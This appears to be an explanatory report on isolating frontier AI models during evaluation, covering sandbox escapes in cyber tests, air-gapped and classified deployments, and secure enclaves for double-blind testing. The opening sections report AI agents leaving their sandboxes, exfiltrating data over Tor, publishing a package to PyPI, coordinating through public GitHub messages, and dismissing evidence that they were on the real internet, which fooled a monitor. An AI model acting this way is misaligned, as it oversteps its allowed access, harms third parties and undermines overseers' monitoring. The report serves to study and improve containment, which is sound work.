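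UK AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs within an hour. The institute has found no real-world harm from the activity, but it says the outcome in several cases depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier. It has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

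| Test | What the sandbox was meant to reach | What let the agents out | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | A package service on OpenAI's network | Unknown flaws in that service | OpenAI, on its own hardware |
| Cyber tests in Irregular's environments | Only the simulated network | An internet connection left open by mistake | The developers |
| UK AISI's practice networks | The practice network and the open internet | Nothing had to fail, because access was deliberate | The developers, for the two models involved |

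In all three cases the agents left through the sandbox's network, not through the connection to the model's API. Hosting by an outside company wasn't the root cause either, since OpenAI controlled the weights, the servers and the test environment and could have disconnected them all together.

### Do cyber tests need the internet?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. A test without it may understate what a model could do for them, and the developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. UK AISI wanted internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and to let agents download the tools they needed.

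Downloading tools is the easier need to meet offline. Before the run begins, an evaluator can copy the packages the model is likely to need onto a server inside the test network. The copy has to be frozen, so that the server never fetches anything and needs no internet connection. OpenAI's package service also meant that its sandboxes didn't have to contact public sites, but it fetched packages on request, so it needed its own internet connection, which the models were able to use.

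The drawback is that an agent may need a tool that is missing from the environment, and so fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. The evaluator can record requests for missing tools, add the packages by hand and repeat the run. This takes time, which is scarce in a 72-hour assessment, but much of the work can be reused for later models.

Simulated services can replace some of the outside world. A document in the exercise told the fictional company's developers to install a package that did not exist, so Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI under that name. If the practice network had included an imitation of PyPI and a scripted employee who installed packages from it, the evaluator could have measured the same attack without harming anyone. In later research, Anthropic has gone further by using another language model to imitate the response to every command.

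Building convincing simulations is expensive, and a model may recognise them. In Anthropic's imitation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI still disagreed in October about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested.

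This is a serious problem for tests of what a model would choose to do, but less so for tests of what it can do. A copied web server has the same flaws as the original, so a model that can exploit a flaw in one can exploit it in the other, provided it makes the same effort in a simulation.

Internet access can also make a test less accurate. The Kimi run was worthless because the answers were online. At UK AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left in public. Because some of these agents had help from earlier ones, an evaluator who runs a test 122 times can't treat the results as 122 independent attempts, and the success rate may overstate what one agent could do alone.

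Some tests require the live internet, such as those of whether a model can gather information about a real organisation or get past the defences that online services use against automated accounts. Such a test needs a short list of permitted hosts, consent from the owners of anything the agent may attack, and someone able to stop the run. It doesn't justify open access for the rest of the programme. UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now says that internet access must be actively justified each time. It also admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

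### What the testers changed

All four organisations stopped some of their tests and then tightened the network, the monitoring or both.

| Organisation | What it stopped | Network changes | Monitoring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, and all work with the research model mainly responsible | Two independent layers of network control; no direct or indirect internet route for high-risk work, except a cached web service for specific needs | Automated review of models' reasoning, with alerts to staff at any hour |
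| Anthropic | External cyber tests of unreleased models, and internal ones briefly | The API-only rule for partners; stronger isolation for its own high-risk cyber tests | A classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
| UK AISI | All related runs, and internal access to the most capable models | Fine-grained controls on its practice networks | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope |
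| Irregular | The affected evaluation | New set-up protocols, with details to follow | More manual review, and an internal team to challenge its security assumptions |

On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes and required each one to run in a small virtual machine. It later removed the package service from that environment. The lasting design is less strict because some research still needs web content. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run behind one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster, so that a single flaw should not be enough to let it out. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that the sandboxes can still reach.

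Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When it reviewed its recent internal tests, it found several more configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It has since resumed internal and external cyber tests.

Live monitoring is difficult because a cyber test consists of attacks, so ordinary security software raises an alarm at nearly everything the agent does. Irregular compares the task to finding a needle in "a highly suspicious haystack". Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. Anthropic tried one on the transcripts of its first three incidents, and it missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

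A closed network makes monitoring much easier. If the sandbox should never contact the outside world, any attempt should trigger an alarm, whatever the agent says about its reasons. If the sandbox has open internet access, someone has to decide which of thousands of connections were part of the exercise.

The incidents also changed Anthropic's view of how far evaluators can rely on a model to stop. In July the company described the failures as mainly operational, because the models had been told they were offline. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer clues, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, because it continued the attack in most replays.

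Outside reviews have looked mainly at the models' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings about the intrusion.

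Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the reviewers. UK AISI also planned a review by METR. METR has searched its own evaluations too, and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

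There is still no agreed standard for when a cyber test should have internet access. Irregular promised a white paper on the subject, and OpenAI said it would contribute, but Irregular does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. OpenAI also said in August that it would review its rules for outside testers, including how it assesses requests for internet access and when a test must stop. For now, Anthropic's rules for its partners are the most specific public guidance from a developer.

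### What a full air gap would have added

If a sandbox really has no route out, moving the model next to it does little more to contain the agent, because the agent's commands run in the sandbox either way. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, even with the models still on its own servers. UK AISI could have prevented the unsanctioned actions on the live internet in the same way, but it wanted a connection.

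An air gap adds protection against mistakes. A sandbox's isolation usually depends on software settings, and in Irregular's case two competent companies were both wrong about them for months. At a site with no outside line, no setting can connect an agent to the internet. An air gap also helps if the agent escapes from its sandbox into the machine that runs the agent loop. That machine is normally online, but at an air-gapped site it would be disconnected, as would any other machine the agent could reach from it.

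An evaluator can get much of this protection without the weights. The tool sandbox can run on separate hardware with no internet line, only a cable to the machine running the agent loop. A firewall on a third device can restrict that machine to the API's address. A wrong setting in the sandbox would not be enough to put the agent online, because the agent would still have to take over the loop's machine and then defeat the firewall or misuse the API connection. Hawk doesn't go this far, since METR leaves the outgoing traffic from Hawk's runner open.

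This setup would not be an air gap by Shirey's definition, because data still crosses automatically, and a sufficiently capable model might find a way through. But for an ordinary hacking test, the remaining risk is probably small compared with the risk of putting another copy of the weights at the evaluator's site. The tradeoff is different for classified test material, because sealing the sandbox does not keep that material from the developer.

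## How have frontier models been run on classified and disconnected networks?

A government that wants to keep its questions from a model's developer has to run the model where those questions are kept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each agreed to some version of this, so a closed model can run without the public internet. Most of these installations were built for officials and scientists to use in their work rather than for testing, but evaluators can still learn from them what it takes for a developer to let its weights run somewhere new.

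### Locked briefcases at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory designs nuclear weapons for the US government. In January 2025, it announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model". The laboratory received the newer o3, which OpenAI released in April.

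Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the model weights in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's own announcement does not mention the delivery, so this detail rests on Vox's reporting. It is plausible because, according to Vox, the laboratory's computers are a closed system with no connection to the wider internet.

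At first, scientists used the model for many kinds of research. In August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons work, which cut off several existing projects. The new subjects include the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory has since reported increased use of the models, according to a headline on its news page.

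Researchers at Los Alamos share Venado with the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, and they use the model from their own desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT. The classified network therefore carries questions and answers automatically between sites in New Mexico and California. The security boundary surrounds this whole network of connected computers, rather than Venado alone.

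That layout would suit a test of what a model knows about nuclear weapons, since the secret questions could stay on a network approved for them. It would be a poor choice for a hacking test, because an agent that escaped from its sandbox would be on a network used for weapons research, even though it could not reach the internet. A laboratory would need to run that kind of test on a separate cluster with no link to its other systems.

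The US government owns Venado, and a contractor manages the laboratory. It is unclear from the public accounts who can read the weights. On ordinary hardware, an administrator with full control of the machine could copy them, so OpenAI is probably relying on the laboratory's guards, security clearances and contract to protect them. Venado had enough hardware, with 2,560 chips that each include an Nvidia Hopper GPU. That is more than fifty times the minimum for the 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

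The copy arrived about a month after the public release. When the laboratory announced on 28 August that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model, o3, GPT-5 had already been out for three weeks. If the machine has no connection to OpenAI, someone has to bring in the files for each new version.

### Cloud regions cut off from the internet

Microsoft and Amazon run separate groups of data centres, called regions, for US agencies that handle classified material. These regions have no connection to the public internet. The cloud company owns and operates the machines, and officials reach the model over a government network. They send it text and receive text back, as they would with a commercial API, and never hold the weights.

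In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated top-secret cloud for US intelligence agencies. In theory, about 10,000 people would be able to use it. The model was static, so it could read the files users gave it but did not learn from them. The isolated version came about 14 months after GPT-4's public release in March 2023, and the agencies still had to test and approve the service.

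The delay was shorter for Amazon's version. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available through Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community, less than four months after their public release. These examples are more than two years old and are weak evidence of today's delays. Claude Gov, Anthropic's later line for national security customers, has no exact public counterpart to compare it with.

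Approval causes part of the delay. Each new version of Claude Gov, for example, has to pass tests. An agency that wants the newest model sooner has to test it faster or accept less testing.

For the developer, the advantage of this arrangement over delivery to a customer is that the weights do not go to a new organisation. Microsoft already ran OpenAI's models in its commercial cloud, and Amazon already ran Anthropic's. A classified region gave each cloud company another site to guard, but its own security-cleared staff look after the machines.

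### A classified system that the developer still controls

A developer can still operate its model's safeguards in a classified cloud. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work in which OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards, including running and updating the classifiers. OpenAI also assigns engineers and safety researchers with security clearances to the work. It says this arrangement lets it independently verify that the department is respecting OpenAI's bans on domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

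To verify that, OpenAI's classifiers have to examine at least some of the users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic told the court that it could not see any of the department's prompts to Claude Gov, which also handles classified work. An evaluator with secret test questions would need to know whether the developer could monitor use of the system it had been offered.

The OpenAI agreement would also be unsuitable for many dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI says it is not giving the department models without safety training or with the "guardrails off", which evaluators often need. In an update on 2 March, OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

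### Hardware that comes with the model

Google sells Google Distributed Cloud, a small version of its cloud that runs in a customer's own building. One edition is built to work permanently without a connection to Google or the internet, and Google made its Gemini models generally available on it in August 2025. The customer gets the hardware, serving software and model as a package, which removes much of the engineering work described earlier.

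Google, a partner company or the customer can operate the on-site system that runs Gemini, and the customer sends requests to the model through an API inside the building. Google says it protects data on the machines with confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory during processing. Confidential computing can also help stop the customer from reading the model's weights. This is an early commercial use of the secure enclaves that some researchers propose for testing.

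Because the disconnected edition never contacts Google, an operator has to bring in each update. Google decides which versions of Gemini to offer for it, and the customer decides when to install them, so the delay before a new version is in use varies from site to site.

| Installation | Who owns or runs the machines | Who is in a position to read the weights | How a new version arrives | Age of the model at the start |
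|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | The US government, through the laboratory's contractor | The laboratory's administrators, unless extra protections stop them | Someone brings in the files | About 1 month |
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's top-secret cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft's cleared staff | Microsoft installs it, subject to the agencies' approval | About 14 months |
| Claude 3 in Amazon's intelligence marketplace | Amazon | Amazon's cleared staff | Amazon installs it, subject to the agencies' approval | Less than 4 months |
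| Gemini on disconnected Google hardware | Google, a partner or the customer, at the customer's site | Google, while the hardware protections are meant to keep others out | The operator loads it | Varies |

The entries on reading the weights follow from who controls the machines, since the companies do not publish lists of the people with access.

### What CAISI's "classified environments" could mean

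The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models and has permission to do so in classified settings. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also says developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and an expert group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives CAISI regular feedback.

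According to NIST's announcement, the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models will undergo testing there, but NIST's wording establishes only that the agreements allow it. NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations, if any, involved a classified environment, whether developers hand over weights, or what kind of network connects the testers to the models.

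The word "classified" refers to the sensitivity of information and the rules for handling it. It does not specify how a computer is connected. Several quite different arrangements would fit NIST's description:

- A developer delivers its weights, and the government runs the model on its own machines, as at Los Alamos.
- A cloud company runs the model in a classified region, and the testers connect over a government network.
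- The developer runs the model in a secure part of its own premises, with cleared staff and an encrypted link to the testers.
- The testers send unclassified questions to the ordinary hosted model, then combine the answers with secret information in a classified room.

The government holds a copy of the weights only in the first arrangement. In the last, every question passes through the developer's ordinary servers. Even a network that carries only classified data may have automated gateways that pass approved files to or from a less sensitive network. A network with such gateways is not air-gapped by Shirey's definition.

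President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

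The order sets conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These would make sense for either a delivered copy of the weights or a login to a hosted model, so they don't show which one the government gets. Thirty days would be enough to carry weights to a cluster that was ready for them, but not to prepare a new site from nothing, given that Los Alamos waited about four months between announcing its partnership and receiving the weights.

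The public has learned little about how the programme works. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. Senator Budd's office raised the reported pause with the White House in its *CAISI Letter* (2026). The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News covered it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

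The type of connection matters when test questions must stay secret. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, published a benchmark called DualChem through its partnership with CAISI. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 expert-curated questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale withholds the questions so that developers can't train models on them, and it has tested about 30 frontier models. If Scale used the developers' ordinary APIs, the developers' servers have received the questions, and keeping them out of training depends on the developers' cooperation.

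### Open-weight models as stand-ins

An evaluator who can't get a closed model can download an open-weight one, install it on an air-gapped cluster and test it without asking the developer. The evaluator can also train away its refusals and study its internal values, which few outsiders can do with a closed model. But the strongest models are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

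The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by subject. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a longer delay in cyber, the field where evaluators most often want strong isolation. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased closed models, which are the ones pre-release evaluators are asked to assess.

An open-weight model works well for rehearsing a test. The evaluator can use it to check whether the tasks are solvable, the scoring is correct and the sandbox contains the agent. None of this requires the strongest model, although a sandbox that contains a weaker agent may not contain a stronger one. A laboratory could also use the rehearsal to train staff and fix its serving software before a developer delivers a closed model.

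Sometimes an open-weight model is the right one to test. A government that wants to know what criminals can do with a model nobody can withdraw should test the models criminals can download, because the results apply directly.

If an open-weight model correctly answers a secret question about weapons, an evaluator should assume that stronger closed models can too, until a test shows otherwise. This inference is uncertain because a model with a higher overall score can still be worse at a particular task, for example if it trained on less chemistry. The evaluator can reduce this doubt by comparing the two models on harmless questions from the same field.

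A failure is much less informative. If Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot complete a simulated attack, the newest closed model still might, because it has had several more months of development. An evaluator who declared the closed model safe based on the substitute's failure would be guessing. Waiting for open-weight models to catch up would not help with a release decision either, because by Raschka's estimate the closed model would already have been on sale for about three months.

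Evaluators also cannot learn how a particular closed model behaves by testing a substitute. Whether the closed model deceives its developer, recognises tests or resists attempts to get past its safeguards depends on its own training and on the filters around it.

### Why most evaluators can't copy these arrangements

In the American cases, the customer was a government with guarded buildings, cleared staff and networks it had already approved for classified information. The developer also wanted the deal. OpenAI says that scientists at the national laboratories give it structured feedback from trying its models on specialised problems, which helps it develop later systems. Government contracts can also bring revenue and influence.

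An independent evaluator offers a developer much less. It may not be able to pay, it may publish criticism, and it often wants an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. This request is more sensitive than Los Alamos's, because o3 was already available to the public when its weights reached the laboratory. Rivals could already study o3 through the API, though without access to its weights. Stealing an unreleased model could give a thief its abilities before the developer's own customers had them.

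Most non-profit evaluators also lack premises secure enough to resist a foreign intelligence service. Google's disconnected hardware, which it sells to companies as well as governments, makes running Gemini offline technically easier. But customers still get the version of Gemini that Google chooses to ship, which may not be the one an evaluator wants to test.

Government institutes outside the United States are in a better position because some have secure buildings and cleared staff. UK AISI already receives unreleased models for testing. A foreign institute would still need the developer's agreement to hold a copy, and might also need the US government's. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June covered every foreign national, including people at allied institutions.

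A smaller evaluator could bring its questions and a few cleared employees to a government site that already has the model. This would have the advantages of a shared facility, but it would let the government control what the evaluator publishes. The reported pause in CAISI's own publications suggests that this control could matter as much as the developers' redactions, because the public gains little from a test if an official can keep the results secret, even if no company can veto it.

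## How can a secure enclave hide the weights from testers and the test from developers?

An evaluator who takes secret questions to a government site keeps them from the developer but has to trust the government with them. A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer, is meant to reduce the trust required. The developer sends in its weights, the evaluator sends in its questions, and the enclave runs the test and releases only the kinds of results both sides agreed to beforehand. The hardware is meant to keep everyone else out, including the machine's administrators.

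Evaluators want to hide ordinary benchmarks from developers as well as classified ones, because questions that reach a developer can end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models. They accept that contracts and no-logging promises have long kept outside tests confidential, but neither rules out an accidental leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

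Homomorphic encryption could in principle hide both the weights and the test without special hardware, because it lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted throughout. But Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, judges it several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models. Enclaves are much faster because the chip computes on unencrypted data, but users have to trust the company that made the chip.

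### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

A company that rents out a computer can normally read everything in its memory. It can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. An enclave is designed to prevent both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers to sign statements, and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key so that outsiders can tell a genuine chip from an imitation. If the secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it signs certificates with, the protection fails.

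Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. No software can read this key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An administrator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

AI models also need GPUs, but the processor blocks GPUs from reading the enclave's memory. Nvidia's solution is a driver that runs inside the enclave, encrypts data and places it in a shared area, where the GPU collects and decrypts it. The GPU holds the weights unencrypted in its own memory, which is in the same package as the chip. Nvidia regards this memory as safe against "everyday physical attack tools", but that doesn't establish whether it would withstand a well-equipped attacker.

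Encryption is no help if the software inside the enclave is dishonest. A program could copy the questions to the outside, or an administrator could log in remotely and change the code. Both parties therefore need to know exactly what is running, from the firmware and the operating system up to the program that runs the test. As the machine starts, each layer measures the next one before handing over control. The measurement is a hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. A common method is to chain the hashes:

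New measurement = hash(previous measurement, next layer)

A change in any layer alters the final value, and software that loads later cannot change it back.

The chip then signs an attestation report that contains the measurements and a public key the enclave created when it started. Only the enclave described in the report can read data encrypted with that key. Without the key, a dishonest operator could pass on a genuine report from one machine and collect the secrets on another.

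### What each side checks before it sends anything

The developer and the evaluator each request a report and include their own random number in the request. The report has to contain that number, so the operator can't reuse an old report. Each side then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If any check fails, that side sends nothing.

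A measurement alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. The parties identify that software through reproducible builds, which let anyone who compiles the published source code in the prescribed way get an identical file, and therefore an identical hash. The evaluator can compile the code itself or leave it to someone it trusts. One honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

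The lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, are closed, so nobody outside the chip company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the same company signs the report anyway, and its code is identical for every customer, so a cloud operator can't use it to single out one evaluator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a fully open design, with a security processor sealed next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, but acknowledges that several technical problems stand in the way.

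The two sides send their material only after these checks, over encrypted links that end inside the enclave. When the test ends, the enclave releases the agreed results and shuts down. The shutdown erases the temporary memory key, and Nvidia's firmware wipes the GPU's memory.

An enclave in a cloud data centre is not air-gapped because of these links, but enclaves can also run at a disconnected site. Nvidia usually verifies GPU reports through an online service. It also offers local verification for air-gapped machines, though the site's list of revoked certificates may be out of date. At a laboratory like Los Alamos, an enclave would make it much harder for administrators to copy the weights.

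### Hiding the code as well as the data

Enclaves were designed to protect one customer from the company that owns the machine. In a double-blind evaluation, the tester and the developer share the machine and also need protection from each other.

A well-known puzzle shows how this can work. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal their bank balance. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave with this program, both check the attestation report, and both send in their balances.

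The millionaires can read the whole program before they trust it. But a developer regards its inference code as a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores answers. An evaluator who can't read the inference code has no obvious way to check that it won't send the questions to the developer.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on complicated programs being made of simple operations. Inference code written with PyTorch, a free AI library, is mostly a long series of calls to public functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. The trade secret is which functions the code calls and in what order. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive parts, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden code calls only functions on an agreed list. The list can include a function that adds numbers, but not one that opens a network connection or writes data somewhere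 from which it would leave the enclave. The hidden code can then use the test questions but can't send them out. An evaluator can hide scoring code from the developer in the same way.

The agreed results still have to leave the enclave, and the list of functions does not control what the results contain. Hidden scoring code could in theory pack pieces of the weights into its output. The developer can guard against this by capping the size of the results, since a table of scores takes up only a few kilobytes.

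PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages this process. Each party uploads its code and secret material and reviews what the other has submitted. The enclave does nothing until both approve the run. Either party can start and pay for the enclave, and the only extra power that party gains is being able to switch it off.

### A biology test that the developer may not see

Suppose a biosecurity group has written 300 questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The questions show which steps are difficult, so the group can't let the developer read them. The group wants to test the helpful-only version of the model.

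The two sides first exchange stand-ins for the model and the test. The developer provides a fake model that accepts questions in the right format and returns nonsense, and the testers provide ten harmless questions about baker's yeast. Each side can then write and debug its code without seeing the other's secrets.

The developer and the group agree to put each question to the model ten times and to send the 3,000 answers only to the group. At 2,000 characters each, the answers come to about 6 megabytes, so the developer limits the enclave's total output to 10 megabytes. Both sides check the attestation report and send in their material. The group's experts then score the answers and tell the developer the overall result.

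| Information | Developer | Biosecurity group | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Already has them | Hidden | Hidden |
| Questions | Hidden | Already has them | Hidden |
| Answers | Hidden | Receives them | Hidden |
| Overall score | Receives it from the group | Calculates it | Hidden |
| How long the test ran, and on what hardware | Visible | Visible | Visible |

The group could instead put a second model in the enclave to mark the answers, so that only a score, and no dangerous text, would leave. But the group could not check the marking, and the second model would need its own memory.

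Because the questions stay secret, the group can reuse them on next year's model or a competitor's and compare the scores. The developer can't train its model on them, but it also can't use them to find out why the model scored badly. If the model does badly on safety, the group might tell the developer the broad topic, which would help it look for the problem without giving away the test.

The developer also gives up its usual monitoring, because it can't read the questions outsiders put to a model without safety training. A dishonest group could use the session to get dangerous advice, so the developer would have to vet the group beforehand and might limit the number of questions. It would take similar precautions before handing over the weights, but here a group that abused its trust would get at most 3,000 answers and no copy of the model.

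### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an early trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI, then named the AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a small model whose weights anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

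Anthropic set up a server with the model weights, and the institute set up one with the test dataset. Each server also held a mock version of its material. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. The real weights and dataset then went over encrypted links to an enclave with an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Only the researcher who started the run received the output.

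*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) explains that the set-up kept the dataset from Anthropic and the weights from the institute. However, Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. A developer would not accept that for a real closed model, so OpenMined still had to find a way to hide code.

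Five rows are far too few to measure a model's knowledge of biology, but the trial gave a first idea of how long the procedure takes. Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%, was spent moving the material, running the model and returning the results. Beers and Toner put the run more loosely at under two hours. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something like the padlock icon that marks a secure connection in web browsers.

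### Gemini in an enclave, 2026

Google announced the first double-blind test of a closed model on 27 August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The paper by Trask and colleagues gives the technical details. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and this time both the weights and the questions were actually secret.

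The first tester was AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on independent checks of AI systems. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a separate test, with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

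According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. The testers learned how the model responded, but the public learned much less because the paper gives no scores, number of prompts or running time for either test. It also gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations will trust an enclave with real secrets, but it doesn't show how safe Gemini is.

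The secrecy was also less complete than the phrase "double-blind" suggests, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge in three respects:

- Gemini's inference code uses some of Google's own functions, which are not in any public library. Rewriting it to use only public ones would have been too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine all of it to the agreed list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
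- Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Its source is public, but each build also requires private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google also ran the data centre. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude. That is reassuring when the cloud company is a neutral third party, but here it was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts. Google could not simply read the enclave's memory, because Intel and Nvidia had made the chips, but AVERI still relied heavily on Google. An enclave in another company's cloud would have been a stronger test, and the 2024 trial had already used an enclave that belonged to neither side.

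The arrangement was still clearly better than an API, where a log that an engineer forgot to switch off could expose the prompts. Google would probably have had to bypass its own protections on purpose to read the prompts in the enclave.

The choice of hardware may also have revealed something about the model's size. The test ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite probably take up less than that. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that developers can regard even the size of their weights as highly sensitive. The largest models need many chips working together, which makes them harder to run in an enclave.

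Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the project's main bottleneck. As in 2024, the machines did not hold the project back.

### Where the figure of "under 5%" comes from

Both pilots' papers put the loss of speed from running in an enclave at less than 5%, but neither measured it. The 2024 paper takes the figure from a benchmark study by the company Phala and its partners. Phala's September summary of the study, *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024), reported a loss below 5% for most typical queries. By the end of October, the study had added a newer chip, the H200, and the figure had risen to 7% in Zhu, Yin and colleagues' *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The 2026 paper cites a post by Nvidia, which explains why the loss should be small but gives no percentage.

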